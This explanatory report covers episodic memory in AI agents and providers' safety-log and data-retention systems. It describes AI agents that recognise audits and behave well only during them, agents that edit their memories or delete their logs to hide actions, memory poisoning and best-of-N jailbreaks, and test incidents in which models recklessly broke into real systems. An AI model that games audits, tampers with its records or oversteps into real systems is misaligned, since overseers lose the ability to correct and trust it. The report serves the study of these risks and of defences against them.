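*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) is about episodic memory, the memory of particular events in which the agent took part. Remembering a trip to Paris is episodic, while remembering that Paris is the capital of France is semantic. Language models have plenty of semantic memory from training. To count as having episodic memory, an agent would only need to combine records of what happened, when and where. Scrub jays seem to meet that standard, since they behave as if they remember what food they hid, where and when.

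DeChant expects developers to add episodic memory because it helps with much more than recall. People with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms such memories, also struggle to imagine future events. If agents build plans from remembered episodes, they should become more capable and harder to predict.

DeChant describes four risks of memory in AI agents, of which deception is the most serious for misalignment. An agent can deny an action without any memory, but to keep up a false story during a long plan, it has to keep track of what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to break the law in a simulation. The model deceived people strategically about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad helps a model think within one task, so this is only indirect evidence about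 memories that last for months.

An agent may also retain things its user would rather it forgot. One family member could use a household robot's memories to spy on the others, and a government could search those memories for signs of political organising.

Memory could make an agent's behaviour unpredictable even without bad intentions. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. When somebody later asks it to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. He also points out that a prompt containing hundreds of bad examples can override a model's safety training. A set of recalled episodes could have the same effect, whether by accident or by design.

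The remaining risk is situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. An agent that remembers its past work could learn when safety audits tend to happen and what they contain, and then behave well only during them.

DeChant gives nearly as much weight to the benefits. Nobody can watch everything a busy agent does, so overseers will need records they can search and query. They cannot explain why an agent did something without an accurate account of what it did. He also suggests that governments could inspect the memories of exported AI systems to confirm the buyers were using them peacefully.

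### Who may change the record

DeChant proposes four principles for designing such memories:

1. People should be able to interpret them, either directly or through reliable summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. Their format should let users separate them cleanly from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit them after creating them.

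The fourth is partly a defence against reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. If developers reward an agent for results it reports from memory, the agent may find it easier to change the memory than to get the results.

DeChant acknowledges some tension between the second and fourth principles. Developers can satisfy both by giving users an editing tool that the agent cannot use. The conflict between user editing and the use of memories as evidence is harder to resolve. A buyer with complete control over an exported system's memories can delete the episodes an inspector is looking for, and an employee who has used an agent for fraud can delete the record of it. Developers could keep both a working memory that the user can edit and a log for overseers that neither the user nor the agent can change. However, providers' logs of agent activity also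 carry privacy risks.

ChatGPT departs from these principles in several ways. Since June 2026 it has been able to update its memories over time to keep them relevant (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). This helps when a user moves house, but a memory the system keeps rewriting is a poor record of what happened. Deletion is also laborious. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat may leave a separate memory made from it. To remove information, the user may also have to look through the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

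### What an agent cannot look up

DeChant's most original point is that an agent's own history is unusually easy to withhold from it. Developers cannot yet reliably delete facts from a model's weights, and an agent with internet access can look up almost anything left out of its training data. The agent's history is neither in the weights nor online, because nobody has published it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how far other kinds of knowledge can be withheld. The researchers filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted learning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering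 keeps the knowledge out of the weights, but the models could still use the information when the researchers supplied it in the context, so a search tool can undo much of the benefit.

An agent's past actions are often recorded in its owner's accounts, even though no search engine can find them. An agent with access to email can read the messages it sent, and a shared document may list every change it made. If a developer trains the next model on records of the current one's work, some of that history also enters the next model's weights. Keeping an agent from learning about its past therefore means restricting its access to these records as well as clearing its memory.

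Limiting an agent's memory could still make audits much more effective. Suppose one task in 100 is a hidden test, and a misaligned agent misbehaves in 200 tasks. If it cannot recognise tests, and each test exposes any misbehaviour, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If it uses its memory to recognise half the tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to about 63%.

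Making an AI agent forget past audits doesn't help much if the next one looks artificial, because models can often recognise a test without remembering earlier ones. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones using only the transcripts themselves. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

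### Separating memory from a changing workload

If an agent makes more unsafe decisions after six months, the cause may be its memory or more difficult work. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this ambiguity in *Remembering More, Risking More*, using 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, as the company approached collapse. Violations accumulated for agents both with and without memory because the emails became more sensitive.

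They therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. They fed an office assistant the first 200 messages in a stream, saved a copy of its memory and asked it a set of 40 questions, without letting it save anything from the test. Then they did the same after 400 messages, 600 and so on. They also put every question to the same model with no memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content could come from a retrieved record. The measure after *ℓ* messages was

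*q*(*ℓ*) = questions with a memory-induced violation ÷ all questions.

The streams were the Enron mailboxes and two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each. None of the messages contained an attack. On the invented streams, *q* reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for memory designs that searched widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that used only recent ones. Enron's rates were lower, at 0.05 to 0.15, but rose in a similar way. Shuffling the messages did not remove the increase, so it depended mainly on how much the memory contained and less on the order of the messages.

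Some failures were simple leaks, such as when an assistant used one diabetic patient's records to answer a question from another. Others came from summarising. One assistant read emails saying that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and condensed them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

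These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose many of the questions because at least one design had failed on them in a trial run. The language model that graded the answers was also too strict. When human annotators checked 855 pairs of answers, they agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the model had attributed to memory. By the annotators' own count, 9.7% of the answers without memory were unsafe, compared with 20.7% of those with it, so memory still roughly doubled the rate in that sample.

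Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the grader's mistakes cannot explain the upward trend because they do not depend on the size of the memory. This is less convincing for cases where the assistant returned a person's own data to them and the grader counted it as a leak, because a larger memory is more likely to contain such data. But such mistakes accounted for only 26 of 159 disagreements between the grader and the annotators, so they probably do not explain the whole trend.

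A second experiment used OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, running on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In each of 20 software tasks, the agent had written itself a note on how to do a routine job, such as checking that a service was working. Following the note carelessly would expose a password. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated memories. Failures increased in all seven combinations of model and agent tested, most steeply for Haiku and least for Opus. With GPT-5.4, the failure rate reached 10% (two tasks) on OpenClaw and 30% (six tasks) on SecLaw. No agent ever pointed out the problem.

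The numbers are small, but the grading was more reliable because a program searched for the password in everything the agent produced. The explanation is less certain, because any long, distracting context might have had the same effect. The dangerous note was there throughout, and only the surrounding text grew.

Both experiments support DeChant's worry about unpredictable behaviour, and the office leaks also support his worry about retention. Neither experiment tests deception or audit evasion, because the agents made mistakes rather than pursuing aims of their own.

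A leak can also become more likely as an agent completes more tasks, even if its memory stays the same. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, quotes results from CIMemories, a benchmark in which models hold over 100 facts about an invented user and must share only those that suit the task. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Telling models to be careful about privacy made them share everything or nothing.

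### When the memories are wrong

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models whose memories mixed bad advice with correct information. The misleading records were mostly accurate but left out a warning or overstated a conclusion. For example, a record might be that coffee had cured a headache, or that drivers commonly use the emergency lane at rush hour.

The benchmark has 108 cases in which a user asks for advice, on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 in which the agent carries out a workflow with tools such as email. Each case has three rounds of related requests, and the program saves the agent's answer to memory after each one. In some runs a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution. A model graded the answers, and its grades matched human labels about 96% of the time on a set of 50. It counted an answer as a failure even if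 the agent merely failed to warn about the risk, which helps explain why the failure rates are so high.

For some models, Xie and colleagues ran the same requests with no memory. For each round, the table shows the percentage of failures first with no memory and then with contaminated memory, without the simulated user's feedback.

| Tasks | Model | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
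| Advice | Qwen3-32B | 50.5 → 85.2 | 71.7 → 91.7 | 66.7 → 89.8 |
| Advice | Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6 → 84.2 | 61.1 → 80.5 | 64.8 → 79.6 |
| Advice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3 → 67.0 | 32.3 → 55.0 | 21.2 → 55.0 |
| Workflows | Qwen3-32B | 78.3 → 77.1 | 83.1 → 86.9 | 89.2 → 89.2 |
| Workflows | Qwen3-Next-80B | 77.1 → 78.3 | 84.3 → 80.7 | 88.0 → 84.3 |

Contaminated memory raised the failure rate on advice tasks by 35 to 42 percentage points in the first round, but it made almost no difference on workflows. Workflow failures rose from round to round even in agents with no memory, so the later requests must have been harder. As with the Enron mailbox, the rise is not evidence that memory was corrupting the agents.

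The effect of biased feedback is better established because the requests were the same with and without it. The nine models' average failure rate on third-round advice tasks was about 75% without feedback and 86% with it. GPT-5's rose from 59% to 78%. None of the nine is among the best models available in late 2026, and newer ones may resist bad advice better.

Xie and colleagues also tried two defences. Telling the models to evaluate their memories critically cut the average first-round failure rate on advice from 76% to 56%. Adding a tool for correcting memories cut it to 38%, but those agents also got a web search tool, so it is unclear which tool caused the drop. On workflows, where the agents got only the correction tool, the rate fell from 76% to 69%.

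The most effective defence lets the agent rewrite its own memory, which breaks DeChant's fourth principle. A developer could keep most of the benefit by having the agent add a correction beside the original record. The program would retrieve only the correction, and overseers could still read both.

Another test replaced the simple memory with A-MEM, a more structured system, which made the two Qwen models safer on workflows than they were with no memory. Qwen3-32B failed 60% of the time in the first round with A-MEM and 78% with no memory. The stored records included correct workflows as well as misleading ones, so wiping the memory might have removed useful lessons about safety.

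### Memory poisoning

An attacker can also plant false records in an agent's memory, which is called memory poisoning. Agents read untrusted text, such as web pages and emails, and may save part of it. In an ordinary prompt injection, hidden instructions in such text hijack the current task. Memory poisoning lasts longer. The planted record can look harmless and have no effect until a relevant task retrieves it weeks later.

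In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious document or web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. His instructions made the ChatGPT Mac app send him the user's later conversations. Companies have since used the technique for marketing. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember the companies as trustworthy sources.

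Success rates in experiments vary with what the attacker can do. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, had an average success rate of at least 80% while altering less than 0.1% of the records, but the attacker needed direct write access to the memory. MINJA, published in 2025, required only ordinary conversations with an agent whose users shared one memory. It planted its records more than 95% of the time, and they produced the intended harm in over 70% of cases. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that MINJA succeeded much less often when the memory already contained many legitimate records, as it would in most real deployments.

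A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, compares the reasoning that several related memories lead to and discounts any memory that disagrees with the rest. Its developers report that it cut attack success by more than 95%. It should work less well if the attacker plants enough records to form a majority. To catch accidental contamination, Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved records before the model answers. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical office and 98% in the registrar's office. Their figures imply that about half its alarms in the first and about 60% in the second were false, so an agent that discarded every flagged record would lose many useful ones. It is simpler to label each record with its source and stop the agent from saving instructions from strangers.

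### From ChatGPT agent to Dots

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent. The company worried that a malicious web page could trick the agent into sending an attacker what it remembered about the user. The limit was meant to prevent misuse by outsiders, but it would also have restricted a misaligned agent.

OpenAI's newer agents, called Dots, start with context from the user's ChatGPT memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each one learns its owner's preferences from feedback, works from its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots launched in September 2026 for more expensive plans, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that they were available worldwide to subscribers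 on the cheaper Plus plan.

The main restrictions now apply to what a dot can access and do. Users choose which apps to connect and can pause the dot at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. According to Riley, this check covers actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can stop a dot over a safety concern. When a dot is looking for ways to help without an assigned task, it has read-only access to connected apps.

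A read-only connection prevents a dot from sending an email on its own initiative, but it does not limit what the dot can find out, and what it finds out could influence what it does once it has a task. Users can open a dot's computer to watch it work, but they have to trust that OpenAI's checks and monitoring catch what they should.

The change makes commercial sense because an assistant is more useful when it remembers its owner. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval. A memory limit alone may also not achieve much here, because a dot with no memory but full access to somebody's email and files could reconstruct a good deal of their life in minutes. With permission, a dot can also work on its owner's laptop, where it might be able to open the memory settings and delete records as if it were the owner. Meeting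 DeChant's fourth principle would then require a block that the agent cannot get around by using the owner's account.

### What agents lose by forgetting

Agents do noticeably worse at some work without memory. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had an agent save reusable routines from websites it had used before. On WebArena, a set of realistic web tasks, it succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 23.5% for a similar agent without the routines. Today's agents are much more capable, so the gap may be different now. However, the routines were general instructions, so an agent could keep them while forgetting the particular events it learned them from.

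Selectively clearing an agent's context can improve its performance. In September 2025 Anthropic used a set of long search tasks to test a feature that clears old tool results from the context. Clearing alone improved performance by 29%, and clearing combined with a memory tool improved it by 39%. The memory tool therefore improved performance by only about 8% over clearing alone (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08).

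A full reset after every task gives the strongest protection. If the developer also clears the agent's files, it prevents one patient's records from reaching another patient and stops a planted instruction from surviving. But the reset happens only when a task ends. A dot that looks for a flat for three months is arguably doing one task, and its context could accumulate as much information as a persistent memory. Resets can also erase safety information, such as the peanut allergy in Frazier and Joseph's example.

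Expiry, which deletes records after a set time, is a milder limit. The memory design that used only recent records was the safest in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' office tests, and expiry also removes outdated facts, such as an old address. However, an agent that writes its own notes can keep an old note past the limit by copying it into a new one before it expires. The program should give the copy the original's date, but that is hard to enforce if the agent rewords the note. An agent that works all year also needs some information for longer than a month, and a short limit would erase it.

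Separating memories by task or by person most directly addresses the leaks in the medical office. If the program can retrieve only the current patient's records, the model never has to judge whether mentioning another's would be appropriate, which CIMemories suggests it does badly. The agent can still learn a patient's preferences over several years. Separation would not have prevented the password failures, which came from the agent's own note on the same job. Separation also keeps an agent from applying a lesson from one client's work to another's unless somebody first removes the private details.

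User approval suits a few important memories, such as an allergy or a standing permission to spend money, but works badly for everything else. Reviewing 50 new records a day at ten seconds each would take more than eight minutes, and most people would soon approve them all without reading. Careful reading might not help much either, because the misleading records in *MemEvoBench* looked reasonable individually, as did the note that led OpenClaw to expose a password.

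## Zero data retention and safety logs for frontier models

Wiping an AI agent's memory leaves the provider's records of what the agent did intact. Companies that sell access to AI models usually log prompts and responses for about 30 days to look for misuse. Some business customers instead have zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its most capable models, arguing that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Customers objected, and by September both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced systems that keep the records in storage the customer controls.

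### What ZDR leaves behind

Customers have to apply to OpenAI for zero data retention (ZDR). By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of its developer services for up to 30 days, but it leaves approved customers' prompts and responses out of them. It scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, which American law requires it to report, and keeps suspect images for a person to review even if the customer has ZDR. Its servers may hold encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same long prompt twice. Some features, such as file storage and batch jobs, keep data even with ZDR. If an agent uses another company's tool, that company's rules apply to whatever the agent sends it.

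These exceptions are small compared with what ZDR removes. As the ChatGPT case showed, a court can't make a provider preserve old conversations it didn't keep. But customers have to trust the provider's account of what it retains.

Safety checks still run under zero data retention (ZDR). Software examines each request as it arrives and can refuse it. It then discards the text, so it cannot use earlier requests when it examines the next one.

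### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out a rule requiring 30-day retention of all customer inputs to, and outputs from, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026. Mythos and Fable share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is limited to approved partners. Customers could keep zero data retention for older models. Nothing changed for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

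By default no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. Automated systems scan it, and if they flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it was flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

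Anthropic holds only some of the logs, because Amazon's cloud company, AWS, stores those from customers who use Claude through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS may have people review flagged traffic and that it does not share the retained text with the model's developer. An attacker who divided the work between Bedrock and Anthropic's own service would therefore leave part of the evidence with each company.

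In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. It nevertheless called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

Many of the objections came from regulated industries. Before a bank can let another supplier store sensitive data, it has to notify its customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that European companies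 find a provider's retention of data awkward to justify under the General Data Protection Regulation.

These duties do not always forbid retention. American health law lets a hospital pass patient data to a supplier that has signed a suitable contract, and OpenAI lets customers with such a contract use certain services for patient data even when OpenAI retains the data. For many companies, then, accommodating Anthropic's rule was probably legal but slow and expensive. The rule was a harder problem for a law firm that had promised clients that no outside company would store their documents, because a new contract with Anthropic would not release the firm from that promise.

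The rule also prevented an independent test of Anthropic's Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The benchmark measures ability, not safety, but an outside safety tester with secret questions would have the same reason to refuse.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that eligible customers would keep zero data retention (ZDR) and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR.

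Anthropic suspended retention for some of its largest customers within about three weeks of calling it essential. It still checks each of their requests as it arrives, and it can withdraw the arrangement. It may also have judged that large, identifiable companies are unlikely to be attackers. But such companies are attractive targets for credential theft, which Anthropic had given as one of its reasons for monitoring.

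### Why one request is not enough

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of a pattern that single checks miss. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access and which security tools can detect it. A student or a system administrator might ask either question, but somebody who asks both about the same company may be planning to break in.

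The value of linking requests can be surprisingly large. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to make each of a series of suspicious requests. Each request then doubles the odds that the user is an attacker. After *n* requests,

odds = (1 ÷ 99,999) × 2ⁿ.

| Linked requests | Probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50,000 |
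| 10 | 1% |
| 15 | 25% |
| 20 | 91% |

A provider that cut off every user after one such request would cut off about 50,000 innocent users for every attacker. If it waited for 20 linked requests, about ten of every eleven users it cut off would be attackers.

The calculation assumes that once we know whether a user is an attacker, one request doesn't help predict the next. Real requests are rarely independent in this way. For example, a consultant hired to test a company's defences asks many of the same questions as an attacker, one after another. If 100 users in every 100,000 do this work, and their requests look exactly like an attacker's, no number of requests can raise the probability that a user is an attacker above 1 in 101. Telling them apart requires other information, such as whether the company has agreed to the test, which the consultant's employer is more likely to have than the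 AI provider.

Linking requests works better against an attack whose pattern no honest user would produce. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If a filter independently stops 99% of the variations, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. Software that analyses the requests together can detect the repetition even if it misjudges each request on its own.

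A provider does not always need to keep the text of requests to link them. In the calculation above, it could keep one number for each account and double it after each suspicious request. But nobody could tell from that number whether the requests were really suspicious, and a provider that discovered a new kind of attack could not search old numbers for it. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks a system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time. In his account, Anthropic wants enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI would leave the case with the customer and keep only the alert.

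A score would also have the advantage that, unlike a 30-day archive, it need not expire. An attacker who sends one suspicious request every two days never has more than 15 in the archive, which keeps the probability at about 25% however long the attack lasts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not argued that 30 days is the period detection requires. Anthropic also has not said how much past traffic EFS will examine at a time.

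### Who holds the text and who reads it

The table compares Anthropic's rule with the two newer systems. The EFS entries apply to a customer that has chosen all three options: its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| Which text | All prompts and outputs | Activity data used for monitoring | Flagged and sampled exchanges |
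| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, with exceptions | The customer | The customer, if it manages its own keys |
| What reads the text | Automated systems, then reviewers if flagged | Anthropic's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What the provider's staff see | Flagged text | No customer text | The category and severity of an alert |
| Who investigates | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |

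*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's guide to setting up PSP. A classifier examines each exchange as it happens. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the text is stored, but no copy of the text. Automated systems can then examine related exchanges together. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity and decides whether to act, for example by restricting the account. The customer investigates, and can share the text with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

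Keeping only part of the traffic protects privacy but can weaken detection. If the classifier referred none of the 20 requests in the earlier example, and the system sampled one exchange in ten, only about two requests would be available to link, and the probability of detection would fall from 91% to about 1 in 25,000. A classifier that referred weakly suspicious requests could prevent much of this loss, but the customer would have to store more.

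EFS appears to monitor more broadly. Anthropic says that its systems will analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Flags will go directly to the customer's own staff for review. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers pay their cloud company for storage. A company that exchanges a billion tokens a day with a model produces roughly 4 gigabytes of text daily, so a 30-day archive would take up about 120 gigabytes and cost around $3 a month at typical prices. Paying staff to review the flags will cost far more.

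In all three designs, the provider's software has to read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the data from a promise that the company's systems cannot. Customer-held keys give the customer some control over those systems. In OpenAI's general scheme for such keys, a data key encrypts the content, and the customer's key service encrypts the data key. To read the content later, OpenAI's software has to send that service a request to decrypt the data key. The customer can record each request and can refuse it, though refusing would also stop the monitoring.

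Once the software can read the text, customers depend on its design to keep it from sending out more than an alert. Trusted hardware with remote attestation could let customers check which software is running. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, discusses this approach in *Improving Safety with Privacy* and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. If a provider published the software, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute, attackers could practise against the misuse detector until they found requests that it missed. The provider could instead let a few independent auditors examine the detector, but customers would then have to trust the auditors.

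### Where the two companies stood in December

OpenAI began phasing in PSP on 22 September, according to Convective. The promised white paper also came out, and by late November OpenAI's documentation referred customers to an appendix in it. Customers who choose ZDR with PSP must provide their own storage.

The same documentation makes OpenAI's promise less firm than it seemed in August. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after written notice. It may then keep their content encrypted on its own infrastructure, without human review unless the law requires it. It may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let its staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI could therefore apply a version of Anthropic's rule, although it would do so customer by customer.

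Anthropic was further behind. In late November, its *Covered Models* page still described EFS as being introduced in phases. The page extended the temporary ZDR offer to Fable 5.2, released that month. On Bedrock, the offer ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. In early November, AWS still described customer-held keys and storage as planned. If they are not ready by the end of the year, some customers will face the same choice as in June.

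### Retention by the customer

With PSP, OpenAI keeps no copy of the text, but the customer must keep one. Convective notes that the customer must not set its storage to delete the records before the 30 days are over. A company that chose ZDR because it wanted no record anywhere now has to protect one. The Stack reports that EFS customers will store the data under their own retention policies, whereas *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* predicts that the 30-day requirement will remain. Anthropic probably could not let customers delete the data immediately, because its software would then have no past traffic to examine.

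Moving the records still improves privacy. Some customers will be easier to break into than Anthropic or OpenAI, but as with on-device processing, a thief has to break into each customer's storage separately, and each break-in exposes only that customer's text.

Storing the text in the customer's account also makes function creep harder for the provider. Anthropic says that it has never trained models on business customers' data without permission and never will, but that is only a policy. With this arrangement, the provider would first have to retrieve the text, and the customer's access records could reveal an unusually large number of reads. However, the customer can also repurpose the archive. An employer that keeps its staff's prompts to catch attackers could later search them for complaints about managers.

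Courts may be able to reach the records through a lawsuit against either the customer or the AI company. Someone suing the customer can demand them like any other business document. American courts can also order a party to produce documents it controls but does not possess, so someone suing the AI company could argue that it controls the records. OpenAI's index and its software's access to the text might support that argument, while the customer's keys would count against it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed the question.

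### When the customer is the attacker

Customer-held records work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials, or an employee uses the bank's account to plan a fraud, the bank wants to know. Its security team can find out whose computer sent the requests and whether anybody authorised them, while Anthropic's reviewers would have only the text.

The arrangement works much worse if the attackers are the people who run the customer organization. An alert sent to them reveals what the software has noticed, so they can change their methods. They control the storage and may be able to delete the records before anyone else reads them. They will not voluntarily give investigators the text.

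OpenAI has some protection against this. It receives the category and severity of each alert and can cut off the customer without their help. Its index should also show that a record has disappeared. But OpenAI would have to act without reading the evidence, and an honest customer doing authorised security research might produce the same alert. Cutting off everyone who triggered such alerts would lose OpenAI many legitimate customers, but if it tolerated them, attackers could claim to be researchers.

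Anthropic's announcement does not mention the company receiving its own copy of EFS alerts. If it receives none, a dishonest customer could ignore the alerts, and Anthropic would have to rely on its checks of individual requests. Anthropic could prevent this by having the software report severe cases to it without the text, as OpenAI's software does.

Both companies offer these arrangements only to approved customers, which should exclude most criminals. Approval is less effective against a front company or a respectable company that a hostile government controls. It also doesn't cover everyone who uses a customer's products. Many companies build services on these models, and Anthropic lets certain products extend the temporary ZDR to their own business customers, so an attacker may be two companies away from anyone Anthropic has checked.

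An attack is also harder to detect when it is spread over several customers' accounts. If a thief divides the 20 requests equally among credentials stolen from five companies, each company's archive contains four. The probability of an attack given four linked requests is only about 1 in 6,000, so none of the companies has much reason to investigate. Given all 20, it is 91%. OpenAI intends PSP to catch people who coordinate across accounts, but connecting accounts at different companies is harder when each company holds its own text than when the provider stores all the traffic and can search it directly.

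### Logs as evidence of misalignment

Logs are useful against misaligned models as well as human attackers. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. The order to stop and the later actions may be in different requests, and software without access to the order could classify each action as harmless.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

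A victim's server logs could show that a model had broken in, but not what it had read beforehand or how it had explained the evidence away. Anthropic probably could not have reached its conclusions without transcripts. Without them, investigators could easily have mistaken recklessness for deliberate deception or innocent error, and each of these three calls for a different remedy.

The incidents are weaker evidence for keeping customers' data because they happened in tests, and a developer can keep full transcripts of its tests without storing customers' confidential work. They support Anthropic's rule only to the extent that similar failures occur in ordinary use and would not show up in testing.

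Rare failures are the most likely to escape testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10 million, and 10,000 customers each give it 100,000 tasks a month. The model would fail about 100 times a month, but an average customer would see one failure every eight years and might dismiss it as a software fault. Only someone who could compare customers would recognise a pattern. With PSP, OpenAI could count the alerts from all its customers if its software had a category for the failure. To learn what caused the failure, OpenAI would need the customers to share their text.

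Most customers would have good reason to share their logs, since they usually want the developer to fix an agent that has misbehaved. This makes customer-held logs a more promising defence against misaligned models than against malicious customers. But a law firm may be unable to share a transcript full of its clients' secrets, and a company whose agent has damaged someone else's systems may not want to create evidence for a lawsuit.

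A coding agent may also have credentials for the customer's cloud account that holds its logs, a weakness that a provider's archive lacks. An agent trying to hide something could delete or alter those logs, which would defeat DeChant's principle that an agent should not be able to edit its own record. Customers can prevent this by keeping the logs under separate credentials, in storage that blocks changes until a set date.

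Thirty days may also be too short. Someone may notice within hours that an agent has broken into a server, but a flaw that it deliberately inserts into a program could stay hidden for a year. By then the company would have deleted every transcript that might show whether the flaw was sabotage or a mistake, unless a monitor had flagged it. A company could keep transcripts of high-risk work, such as changes to security software, for longer and delete routine ones sooner. Investigators would then have more of the evidence they need, without the company keeping everyone's transcripts longer.

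### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some logs regardless of what an AI provider and its customers agree. Article 12 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they worked and identify risks. The company that provides the system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. Organisations that use the system have a similar duty. For these uses, the rules are now due to apply from December 2027.

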